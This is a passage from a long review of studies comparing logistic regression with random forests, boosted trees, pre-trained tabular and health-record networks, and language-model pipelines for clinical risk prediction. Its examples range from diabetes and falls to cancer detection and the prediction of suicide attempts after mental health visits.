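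| Method | Median patients needed to come within 0.02 of its own full-data AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 |
| Random forest | 3,404 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 |
| Neural network (one small hidden layer) | 12,298 |

Logistic regression reaches its best performance with less data than XGBoost, but that best can be lower. On the full datasets, its AUC was on average 0.028 below XGBoost's. Eight of the datasets were artificial, generated from smaller real ones. Judging by their sizes, these are the seven with exactly a million patients and one on breast tumours, and they account for most of the gap. On the other eight, logistic regression trailed by about 0.012. The regressions had no curved terms, so a more careful model might have narrowed even that smaller gap.

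*The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* reports a similar result for decisions about injured patients. In an American trauma registry, logistic regression gave stable results from 25 events per parameter, while XGBoost needed 1,000. With 1,000 events per parameter, the two methods assigned almost the same shares of patients to the wrong level of care.

### The argument from many good models

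If noise limits what any model can achieve, many different models may come close to the limit. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define the competitive set as every model f of a given kind whose error on test patients is within a small margin ε of the best:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Noise makes this set larger. If a patient's true risk is 28%, a model that predicts 25% and one that predicts 30% have nearly the same expected error, because chance decides most of what happens to the patient. Two models can differ by this much on thousands of patients and both stay within the margin. Overlapping predictors enlarge the set further, since two models can use different markers of kidney function.

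Rudin argues from this that a readable model probably exists wherever many models predict well. A team that starts with a black box and searches hard enough should therefore expect to find a readable model that predicts about as well.

The argument assumes that readable models can come close to the true pattern using the available predictors, since a large set could otherwise consist entirely of complicated models. This is plausible for the seven diabetes predictors but not for the raw pixels of a scan, where no short formula could pick out a tumour. The argument also assumes that the margin is too small to matter to patients and that somebody can find the readable model, which may take more skill and computing than fitting a standard one.

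The argument can fail even on tabular data. In the cancer simulation, regression stayed 0.05 behind when a random forest had generated the outcomes. The argument is a good reason to build and test a readable model, but only testing can show whether that model is good enough.

### Equal accuracy, different risks for the same patient

When many models are equally good, a patient's predicted risk may depend on which one the hospital happens to have. Miller and Blume simulated patients with five predictors and trained each kind of model 100 times, each time on a new sample of 500 patients. Every kind had an average accuracy between 72% and 74%.

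They then looked at patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, and measured the width of the range that held the middle 95% of each patient's 100 predictions.

| Model | New sample of 500 each time | New sample of 5,000 each time | Same 500 patients, new random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 8 points | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squared and paired terms | 41 points | 13 points | 0 |
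| Network with one hidden layer | 39 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49 points | 15 points | 14 points |

With 500 training patients, one version of the larger network could give a patient a risk of 20% and another version could give the same patient 65%. Regression's predictions varied less, but still a lot, and adding more terms made them about as variable as the smaller network's. A model's flexibility therefore seems to affect this variation more than whether it is a network.

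The last column isolates the effect of the random weights a network starts training with, a problem that standard regression doesn't have. Different starting weights lead to different final models even when the patients are the same, whereas logistic regression has a single best solution, which the usual fitting program finds every time. Miller and Blume describe the effect as comparable to that of drawing new patients, but with 500 patients it was less than a third as large for both networks.

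They also measured how often two trained versions of a model disagree about whether a patient's risk is above the treatment threshold. For example, if 70 of 100 versions put a patient above the threshold, 42% of possible pairs disagree. Disagreements were common only for patients whose risk was near the threshold.

The simulated outcomes came from a logistic regression, which gave regression an advantage. Miller and Blume therefore repeated the test on real patients from GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attack. Predictions from networks again varied more than those from regression. The variation was greatest among the patients at highest risk, who were well above the 7% threshold, so much of it would not have changed their treatment. The models were all about 92% to 93% accurate, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good. Since 7% of patients died, predicting that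 everyone survives would be right 93% of the time. The models also had similar log loss, which takes the predicted probabilities into account.

A stable prediction can still be wrong, since a regression that leaves out an important interaction will give the affected patients the same wrong risk estimate every time. Teams can also make a network's predictions more stable by averaging several versions, as the pneumonia researchers did with ten. But if two models are equally accurate, a doctor has good reason to prefer the one whose predictions depend less on chance.

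### The benchmarks of 2026

The networks in the 2019 review were mostly small and trained from scratch. TabPFN, which did about as well as a penalised regression in Ebrahim's simulations, is a transformer from the company Prior Labs. Its developers pre-trained it on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it data on past patients with known outcomes and on new patients, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. Pre-training could therefore reduce the need for thousands of events. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of general rather than clinical tables, pre-trained networks of this type led on small datasets.

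*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve established methods on twelve medical tasks. The tasks included predicting survival with colorectal cancer and detecting amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, usually by no more than 0.02 AUC. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long.

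The comparison somewhat disadvantaged TabPFN because, for each task, the researchers picked the best of the twelve established methods by its test score, and the highest of twelve scores will partly reflect luck. Five of the twelve tasks also came from a single cancer registry. Of the 21 earlier studies that Shaktah and colleagues list, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods and seven had mixed results.

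The wins for "established machine learning" include none for logistic regression, which was one of the twelve methods. Boosted trees won eleven of the twelve comparisons among established methods, and a random forest won the other. A doctor can't follow the calculations of these models any better than a network's. In this study, LightGBM, the program that won most often, could use up to 500 trees with as many as 127 end points each, or more than 60,000 numbers.

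The regression may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers replaced every missing number with −9. A tree can put patients with −9 in a separate branch, but a regression fits a straight line and treats −9 as a real, extreme measurement. A careful analyst would have handled missing values differently for the regression.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten methods on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital. TabPFN and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, did best overall. How logistic regression compared with them depended on the dataset. It nearly tied with CatBoost on one (0.785 against 0.786) and matched it on another at 0.887, where TabPFN scored 0.901. On a third, it scored 0.831, more than 0.05 below both CatBoost (0.883) and TabPFN (0.887).

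Most of the other deep networks in that study did poorly. One, TabNet, had an AUC of 0.350, far below chance, which suggests something went wrong in its training. TabNet also did worse than tree-based methods in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, which tested models on emergency and intensive-care data. XGBoost was often the strongest method there, with pre-trained networks closing the gap.

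Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, examined the limits of pre-trained networks using small clinical datasets and large groups of intensive-care patients. Networks like TabPFN made good use of small samples. For much larger groups, a common approach is to search for past patients who resemble the new one and give the network only those. This worked less well as the number of varied predictors grew and as outcomes became rarer. Irrelevant variables can make two patients look alike when they aren't, and when few patients had the event, the search returns mostly patients who didn't.

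Pham and colleagues trained the search to focus on variables relevant to the outcome, which improved the detection of very rare events by up to 12% in relative terms. Pre-training on artificial tables therefore doesn't remove the difficulties of hospital data, though better methods can reduce them.

All three 2026 benchmarks give the models one row of values per patient, so they don't show how well networks do with full sequences of records. Boosted trees usually beat plain logistic regression in these tests. The pneumonia and readmission results suggest that a generalized additive model, which is readable and can fit a curve to each variable, could make up much of the difference, but none of the three benchmarks includes one.

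### Using a black box to improve a readable model

A team can also use a black-box model to find what its regression misses. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, which appeared in November. They predicted falls and related injuries within a year among 220,341 Scottish adults aged 50 or over, 8,489 of whom had such an event. Their interpretable model was a Cox regression, which adds up weighted predictors much as logistic regression does but predicts how soon an event will happen.

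They first trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts the timing of events. Then they used SHAP to see how the forest used each predictor, and turned the results into suggestions for the Cox model. These included dropping 15 of the 59 predictors, using curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and letting the effect of age depend on frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and loop diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water).

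The measure of success was the C-index, which resembles the AUC but measures how often the model correctly ranks who has the event first. The revised Cox model had a C-index of 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the original. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain was probably real but very small. Calibration hardly changed, and the revised model had 70 parameters instead of 73.

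The small gain fits the idea that effects in tabular clinical data are close to additive. The random forest pointed to nonlinear effects and interactions in data with thousands of events, but adding them barely improved the ranking of patients by risk.

Yan and Tsaftaris also repeated the analysis with all 409 variables in the records. Here the forest was most useful for identifying predictors to remove. They used it to cut 304 variables, and the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722. The larger model's predictions had been too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.846 (1 is ideal), and the revision raised the slope to 0.952.

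Rudin's objection to relying on explanations of black boxes is weaker here, because no doctor has to trust the forest or its SHAP scores. If an explanation is misleading, the team adds a useless term or misses a good one, but the team can check the finished Cox model directly. All these results come from one region of Scotland, so the chosen terms still need testing elsewhere. Even in that region, going from 59 candidate predictors to 409 raised the revised model's C-index only from 0.719 to 0.722.

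## Hospital records: deep networks against logistic regression on event counts

The benchmarks above gave every model one row of values per patient. A hospital's structured records (coded diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and visits) form a long, dated list for each patient, which a deep network can process in order. Logistic regression needs a fixed set of predictors, so someone must first convert the list into a row of numbers. Networks might therefore have a bigger advantage here than on data that already come as a table.

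Google researchers made an early case for deep networks in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks on the full records of adult patients at two American academic hospitals, including doctors' notes at one of them, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays, unplanned readmissions and discharge diagnoses. In the main text, the networks clearly beat versions of short clinical scores built on a few variables. But a logistic regression in the supplement, which used many more predictors from the records, came close to the networks on deaths, long stays and readmissions, so the main text's comparison greatly overstates what deep learning added.

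### From a dated record to a row of counts

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, describe a typical way of preparing records for a model that can't read sequences. They group diagnoses by section of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and drugs by section of a similar classification for medicines. "Ischaemic heart diseases" is one such group, and "beta blocking agents" is another. This reduces many thousands of codes to 388 groups. They then count the entries in each group over two windows, the 365 days before the prediction and everything earlier, which gives 2 × 388 = 776 numbers per patient.

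A logistic regression on these counts gives each one its own weight. Grouping codes helps because many individual codes are too rare for a model to learn a reliable weight for them. Gao and colleagues used the counts with other kinds of model, and grouping improved predictions on every task they tried.

As an example, take an invented woman of 71 whose doctors want a prediction on 1 June 2026.

| Date | Entry | Group | Window |
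|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes | Earlier |
| March 2023 | Metformin | Diabetes drugs | Earlier |
| August 2025 | Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | Other heart disease | Past year |
| February 2026 | Heart failure | Other heart disease | Past year |
| February 2026 | Furosemide | Diuretics | Past year |
| April 2026 | Furosemide | Diuretics | Past year |
| May 2026 | Heart failure | Other heart disease | Past year |

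Her row has a 3 for other heart disease in the past year, a 2 for diuretics in the past year, a 1 for earlier diabetes, a 1 for earlier diabetes drugs, and zeros in the other 772 columns.

The row no longer distinguishes atrial fibrillation from heart failure, because ICD-10 puts both in the same section. It also omits the order of events. Her heart failure came back in May while she was taking furosemide, which suggests that the treatment isn't working. Another patient might have had two entries for heart failure in July 2025, then started furosemide and had no further trouble from heart failure. If their other entries match, the two patients have identical rows, and any model that uses those rows must give them the same risk.

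An analyst can recover some of this by designing features by hand, such as "heart failure in the past 90 days" or "heart failure recorded after a diuretic". But the analyst has to think of each feature, and different outcomes may need different ones.

### How a pre-trained record model reads the sequence

A pre-trained record model is meant to find such patterns by itself. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 130 million weights, trained on the records of about 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. It has nearly the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, but reads medical codes instead of words. Each history begins with the year, age, sex and race, and continues visit by visit. A symbol between visits gives the number of days that have passed, so the network can distinguish two entries for heart failure ten days apart from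 two a year apart.

In pre-training, the network reads the beginning of a patient's history and predicts the next entry, so no one has to choose an outcome. Training adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the true next entry. Over millions of histories, it learns which events tend to follow which, and after what delay. It can then summarize any patient's history as 768 numbers.

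Researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to those 768 numbers, a method called linear probing, or they can fine-tune the model by continuing to train all its weights on the outcome they care about. With linear probing, the final step is the same readable formula that doctors have used for decades. However, none of the 768 numbers has a clinical meaning, so the model as a whole is still a black box.

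Pang and colleagues compared both approaches with a logistic regression on counts of codes, using Columbia patients. The AUCs were:

| Prediction | Regression on counts | Regression on the network's summary | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, heart failure | 0.641 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| Heart failure after type 2 diabetes | 0.779 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Hospital admission within two years | 0.762 | 0.825 | 0.851 |
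| Death within a year of going home | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Stroke within a year of atrial fibrillation | 0.705 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Bypass surgery within a year of coronary disease | 0.848 | 0.910 | 0.917 |

The first two columns both show results from logistic regression, so the differences between them come from the features. The network's summaries did better than counts on all six tasks. Fine-tuning increased the lead over counts to between 0.013 and 0.089, much larger than the differences on most of the clinical tables in the last section.

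The regression on counts wasn't a strong baseline, though. Pang and colleagues ran it with the software's default settings but tried ten combinations of settings when fine-tuning the network. Better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap on the smaller tasks. The lack of tuning seems less likely to explain the largest gap, for hospital admission, because that task had 722,295 patients and overfitting is less of a problem with so many. Grouped codes, time windows or curated features might have helped more there, but the study didn't test them.

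The same network can also make predictions without training on the outcome. Pang and colleagues had it continue each patient's history 50 times and used the share of continuations that contained the event as the patient's risk. For readmission with heart failure, this gave an AUC of 0.668, higher than that of the regression trained on labelled patients. With 50 continuations, however, the predicted risk can only change in steps of two percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events.

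### Results on a public benchmark

Hospitals rarely share their records, so other researchers usually can't check results like these. EHRSHOT is an exception, with de-identified records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks. Its release included CLMBR, a model pre-trained on other Stanford records. MOTOR, a later model, learns by predicting when thousands of different events will happen rather than which entry comes next.

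Pang and colleagues list average AUCs for two groups of tasks. The first group, hospital outcomes, covers long stays, transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days. The second group, new diagnoses, covers whether doctors will first record each of six diseases in the following year.

| Model | Hospital outcomes | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | 0.719 | 0.749 |
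| Random forest on counts | 0.751 | 0.684 |
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| CLMBR | 0.824 | 0.707 |
| MOTOR | 0.836 | 0.756 |
| CEHR-XGPT, fine-tuned | 0.833 | 0.759 |

On average, CLMBR scored 0.105 higher than logistic regression on hospital outcomes but 0.042 lower on new diagnoses. The first result is more solid because CLMBR scored higher on all three outcomes, by between 0.059 and 0.147. Most of the gap on new diagnoses comes from coeliac disease, where CLMBR scored 0.557 and the regression 0.758. Only 1.3% of the cases in that task were positive, so both scores are very uncertain. Without coeliac disease, the two models are nearly tied on new diagnoses, with averages of 0.736 for CLMBR and 0.747 for the regression.

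The two groups may differ because a transfer to intensive care depends on how a patient's condition has changed recently, which a sequence captures well. High blood pressure and high cholesterol develop over years, so a count of related problems may contain most of the useful information. Consistent with this explanation, the newer models beat the regression by more than 0.11 on hospital outcomes but by only about 0.01 on new diagnoses.

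The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On hospital outcomes, CLMBR's lead is 0.105 over logistic regression but only 0.050 over boosted trees that use counts. Gao and colleagues found that this lead could disappear. They gave their 776 grouped counts to LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, and to TabPFN, and reported the better of the two for each task. Averaged over the same three hospital outcomes, the count-based models had an AUC of 0.801 and CLMBR had 0.772. The count-based models also did better on four of the five new diagnoses tested.

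Several changes could explain this reversal. Gao and colleagues made one prediction per patient, at the earliest opportunity in the main comparison, so CLMBR had shorter histories to work from. When they used the latest opportunity instead, CLMBR was narrowly ahead on long stays. They also passed CLMBR's summaries to LightGBM and TabPFN rather than to a logistic regression. For intensive care, CLMBR's AUC was 0.746 with LightGBM but 0.825 with TabPFN, so a different final step might have helped it on other tasks too.

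Gao and colleagues recommend counts partly because they are simple and interpretable. The counts are, but LightGBM and TabPFN combine them in ways no doctor can follow. The study didn't include a logistic regression on the same grouped counts, so it doesn't show that an interpretable model would have matched CLMBR.

They also used SHAP to find the counts that mattered most to LightGBM on four of the tasks. On each task, the top five all came from the past year. They suggest that the exact order of events and the distant past may matter less for these predictions. The evidence about order is weak, because LightGBM wasn't given the order of events, so the SHAP results can't measure how useful that information would have been.

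### Predicting cancer three years ahead

The pre-trained models did better in a study of cancer. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) used records from All of Us, a large American research programme whose volunteers share their health data. They tried to predict a cancer diagnosis from what the records contained three years earlier. They compared MOTOR and CEHR-GPT (a close relative of CEHR-XGPT) with a baseline of XGBoost, which generally did better than logistic regression in this study.

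| Cancer | XGBoost | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

MOTOR had the highest AUC for all eight cancers, but it also had laboratory results and other observations that XGBoost lacked. CEHR-GPT used the same kinds of data as XGBoost and had a higher AUC for every cancer except ovarian, with an average lead of 0.035 across all eight. Its results are therefore better evidence than MOTOR's that pre-training itself helps. Park and colleagues report that adding laboratory data to CEHR-GPT barely improved it, so the extra data may not explain much of MOTOR's lead.

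The AUCs for some cancers are inflated because the researchers used the same control group, which included both men and women, for every cancer. A prostate cancer model therefore gets a higher AUC by ranking men above women, which doesn't help a doctor decide which men to test.

The breast cancer results have a different problem because some of the women had probably had breast cancer before their recorded first diagnosis. When Park and colleagues examined their XGBoost model with SHAP, the most important features included "carcinoma in situ of the breast" and "acquired absence of breast", even three years before that diagnosis. A reader could have spotted the same error from the largest weights in a logistic regression. Park and colleagues consider this kind of check nearly infeasible for the pre-trained models because of those models' size and design, so similar errors in them could be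 much harder to find.

### Networks without pre-training

Deep networks trained from scratch have done less well on records. John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, compared two deep networks, a ResNet and a transformer, with lasso logistic regression and XGBoost. They trained the models on six databases from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, then tested them on those six and five more. The models predicted dementia within five years, lung cancer within three, and bipolar disorder within a year of a first diagnosis of major depression.

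On new patients from the database used for training, the four methods didn't differ reliably. On other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost ranked patients significantly better than the two networks. This difference came from models trained on the four smaller databases. When trained on either of the two largest, both American, the four methods performed about equally well on other databases. The larger of these two had 306,923 people who developed dementia, whereas the four smaller databases had between 587 and 3,094 each.

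One transformer was trained to predict lung cancer from a South Korean hospital's records, which contained only 41 cases. It had an AUC of 0.85 on test patients from the same hospital but did not generalise well to the other databases. Testing it only on that hospital's patients would not have revealed this problem.

John and colleagues gave every model the same yes-or-no features, one for each diagnosis or drug in the past year, so the transformer received no sequence of events. The study therefore did not fully test what networks can do with records. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that sequences and pre-training might change the result.

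Sequences alone were not enough in a later British study. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) predicted emergency hospital admissions within a year among older patients with several long-term conditions. They trained their models on general practice records from 570,125 patients. Their network linked each event to later ones with a strength of e^(−γt), where t is the time between the events and γ is a decay rate that the network learned. They compared it with a lasso logistic regression and a random forest.

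In cross-validation, the network did slightly better than the lasso, with an AUC of 0.712 against 0.705. On the held-out test patients, the lasso did better, with 0.733 against 0.702. The lasso was also better calibrated, with a slope of 0.817 after recalibration compared with 0.391 for the network, whose predictions were far too extreme. Recalibration is supposed to correct this, so something may have gone wrong in the training or the recalibration, and the network's results may understate what the method can do.

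Aslam and colleagues suggest that general practice records are too sparse for the network's handling of time to help much. Patients may go months without an entry, whereas hospital records can have many in a day. The researchers had also used a lot of clinical knowledge to turn raw codes and test results into 260 conditions. For example, they counted a patient as diabetic if HbA1c, a standard measure of long-term blood sugar, was 6.5% or higher. This preparation makes it easier for a simple formula to predict well.

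### Language models as predictors

General language models can also process records once the codes are converted to text. They have not been trained on the hospital's patients, but their training data includes a great deal of medical text. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single model, prompted with a patient's record, did not reliably beat count-based methods, so they tested a pipeline of two models. The first takes a list of events, with the patient's age at each one, and writes a short summary tailored to the prediction task. The second, a smaller model trained on that task, converts the summary into a probability.

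In one case, a 66-year-old's record included a blocked bile duct, an infection of the bile ducts and abdominal pain. The first model summarised these as signs of a moderate risk of pancreatic cancer, and doctors diagnosed the cancer within the year. A doctor can check whether such a summary is accurate, but can't see how the second model used it.

On average, the pipeline scored only slightly higher than the grouped counts, with 0.810 against 0.801 on hospital outcomes and 0.773 against 0.770 on new diagnoses. It did much better on lupus (0.837 against 0.704) and worse on high blood pressure (0.682 against 0.729). Its best version used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, so current models might do better.

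Language models have a clearer advantage when there are very few patients to learn from. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, on three small clinical tables. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of leukaemia a patient had. They prompted each model with 10, 20 or 50 past patients with known outcomes, followed by a new patient, and used the probability of the model's answer as the predicted risk.

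With ten past patients, the language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94 and beat logistic regression, tree-based methods and TabPFN on all three tasks. With 20, they still led reliably on sepsis and stomach cancer, but at 50 the advantage had mostly gone. The researchers chose datasets published after the language models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

Bigan and Dufour then removed all the medical context, replacing names such as "creatinine" with codes and rescaling the numbers. The language models' performance fell to the level of the other methods. Their advantage therefore came from prior medical knowledge rather than a better way of finding patterns in ten patients. In the sepsis data, only one or two of the ten patients had died, so a regression had very little data for estimating the weights of 20 variables.

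A doctor with data on only ten patients would use a published score, with weights from thousands of earlier patients, rather than fit a new regression. Bigan and Dufour didn't test such a score, so their comparison is less favourable to language models than it looks. They also work for a company, TinyPred. Their language models needed recalibration because almost all the raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

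### Scores and rules written by language models

Researchers can also use a language model's medical knowledge to build a readable model that makes predictions without the language model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, one such system. It produces short checklists in which every item is worth one point.

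A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, first proposes rules. It is given descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patients' records. Ordinary code then tests each rule on the data and drops those that predict poorly or flag mostly the same patients as a rule already kept. A second language model rejects rules that make no medical sense. A third assembles a checklist from the rest and revises it based on how well each version performs in the code's tests. Finally, the code chooses the number of points that counts as high risk.

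One checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It relies mainly on FEV₁, the amount of air a person can breathe out in one second, expressed as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best in five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ is 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV₁ is 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |
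| **High risk** | **2 or more** |

A reader can see from the rules that a patient whose FEV₁ is 28% meets both the second and the third, and so is at high risk whatever the other answers. This might be easy to miss in a larger model. The first rule also keeps some information about time that a simple count would lose.

On eight tasks from two American intensive-care databases, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. Its AUC was higher than logistic regression's on four tasks and lower on four, with differences between −0.05 and +0.04. Older methods for building simple scores averaged between 0.62 and 0.68, except AutoScore, which averaged 0.72 but produced scores that are harder to add up in one's head. When a language model wrote the checklist from medical knowledge alone, without testing the rules on patient data, the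 average fell to 0.59.

On patients from other institutions, the checklists also beat some established scores, including SOFA, which doctors use to measure organ failure. Researchers asked eighteen clinicians to compare AgentScore's checklists with scores from another method, FasterRisk, and to assume that both predicted equally well. The clinicians preferred to deploy AgentScore's checklists in 81% of the comparisons. Unlike logistic regression, a checklist doesn't directly give a probability. Someone must first measure how often patients with a given total, such as two points, have the outcome.

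In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes its rules as a short Python program, with a comment explaining each branch. The model starts from statistics about the data and its own suggestions for clinical thresholds. After each version, it receives examples of patients the program misclassified, makes a small change and records the reason. The system keeps every version and selects the one that does best on separate validation patients. Automatic checks confirm that the code loads properly, but nobody checks whether the medical reasons in the comments are correct.

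Xu and colleagues report that the programs did especially well with little training data. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value with the share of true cases found. Half of the test patients had the outcome, so flagging everyone gives a positive predictive value of 0.5 and finds every case, for an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. With ten training patients, the programs scored 0.623 for depression, predicted from blood measurements, which is worse than flagging everyone. They scored 0.685 for a task in critical care, which is barely better than flagging everyone.

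More training data didn't solve this problem for depression. With 1,000 training patients, the highest F1 was 0.664, from a program written by GPT-5.5. The program found 90% of the people with depression but also flagged 81% of those without it, so only about 55% of its predictions were correct. Results were better in critical care, where the highest F1 was 0.731.

The programs may be more useful when hospitals change what they record. Xu and colleagues simulated a switch between two ways of assessing sepsis, in which one set of measurements replaced another and data from only 40 patients were available under the new system. The language model revised the old program, and anyone could compare the two versions line by line. The revised program found more of the true cases than one written from scratch, but both were right for about 59% of patients.

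## Suicide risk after a mental health visit: 100 predictors against 1,500

A pre-trained network learns about timing from the sequence of a patient's records, but researchers can also encode timing by hand, with predictors such as the number of months since the last depression diagnosis. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) did this to predict suicide attempts, using 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. They compared the results with those of a much simpler model that the same research network had already published.

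### The earlier model

Simon, Johnson and colleagues built the simple model from about 20 million visits to the same seven systems (*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 2018). It estimates the risk that a patient will attempt suicide in the 90 days after seeing a mental health specialist. A separate version covers visits to general doctors who record a mental health diagnosis.

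Simon and colleagues started with 313 yes-or-no predictors and interactions, drawn from up to five years of records. These covered diagnoses, psychiatric drugs, hospital care, past suicide attempts and answers to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose ninth item is about thoughts of death or self-harm. For specialist visits, the lasso kept 94 of them, and the researchers then re-estimated the weights without the penalty. The strongest predictors included diagnoses of depression and drug abuse in the past five years and the most severe answer to the ninth item in the past year. The researchers note that most mental health clinicians would already know these risk factors.

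The model handles time with overlapping windows. It has separate weights for a suicide attempt in the past three months, the past year and the past five years. An attempt two months ago adds all three weights, one eight months ago adds two, and one three years ago adds only the five-year weight. Recent attempts therefore count for more, although the number of days since an attempt is not an input to the model.

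Anyone can look up the weights, but related weights have to be read together. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) lists the largest ones for general medical visits. A drug use disorder recorded in the past five years, including today, has a weight of +1.30, while one recorded before today has a weight of −0.81. A patient with an old diagnosis gets both weights, for a total of +0.49, and a patient diagnosed for the first time today gets the full +1.30. Someone who read only the negative weight could wrongly conclude that an old drug problem protects against suicide.

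### Adding the timing

Shortreed and colleagues created 41 timing variables for each type of mental health diagnosis and 23 for each type of psychiatric drug. For depression, these included the number of days with a diagnosis in the last 1, 3, 12, 24 and 60 months, the time since the first and latest diagnoses, and whether diagnoses had become more frequent recently. These variables and the other predictors totaled about 1,500.

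The researchers trained a lasso regression, a random forest and a neural network on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. They averaged the three models' predictions to make an ensemble. They used the earlier model's published weights without adjusting them to the new data. They counted any recorded diagnosis of self-harm, fatal or not, as a suicide attempt. In the test set, 0.65% of specialist visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days.

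The last two columns below cover the visits with the highest 1% of predicted risks.

| Model | AUC | Attempts predicted per 1,000 flagged visits | Visits followed by an attempt per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier regression, about 100 predictors | 0.848 | 149 | 104 |
| New lasso regression | 0.850 | 160 | 104 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 109 | 111 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 116 | 113 |
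| Ensemble of the three new models | 0.858 | 123 | 111 |

The ensemble's lead of 0.010 over the earlier model is probably real, since the test set had more than 4.5 million specialist visits. Averaging only the lasso and the random forest gave an AUC of 0.857, so very little of the lead depends on the neural network. On general medical visits, the ensemble's AUC was 0.847 and the earlier model's was 0.839.

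The new lasso is the cleanest test of the timing variables because it is also a regression, and it gained only 0.002. The overlapping windows may already have contained most of the useful information about time. Similarly, *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events*, a later study of emergency department patients, found that monthly counts and trends in past care did not meaningfully improve on a single yes-or-no variable for any mental health care in the previous 180 days.

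### Seven more in every thousand

The positive predictive values were 10.4% for the earlier model and 11.1% for the ensemble. If a health system flagged 1,000 visits with each model, 104 of the earlier model's visits and 111 of the ensemble's would be followed by a suicide attempt. Those seven additional visits probably represent fewer than seven additional people, because one person can have several flagged visits before the same attempt.

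Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, tested a slightly modified version of the earlier model at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which had not contributed data to it. The AUC was 0.82, and the 99th-percentile threshold produced a median of 14 alerts per weekday, or roughly 3,600 a year. If the ensemble's advantage held there, about 25 more of those alerts each year would come before an attempt. The number of attempts prevented would be lower, since no treatment works every time.

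The choice of threshold matters much more than the choice of model. At the top 1%, switching from the earlier model to the ensemble raised the share of pre-attempt visits flagged from 16.0% to 18.2%. In Simon and colleagues' data, moving the simple model's threshold from the top 1% to the top 5% raised this share from 16.8% to 43.7%. The lower threshold also creates more work, as the median number of alerts in Northern California rose from 14 to 162 per weekday.

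The extra seven would matter most where the number of places is fixed, for example in a programme run by a few specially trained therapists. The ensemble would direct the same amount of care slightly better. A health system would have to weigh that benefit against the work of programming and maintaining 1,500 predictors instead of 100, and recalculating them for every patient. For an inexpensive response, such as a phone call or a longer conversation, lowering the threshold would reach far more people. A flag from either model could not justify holding patients against their will, since almost 900 of every 1,000 flagged visits were not followed by a recorded attempt.

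### Where the simple model does worse

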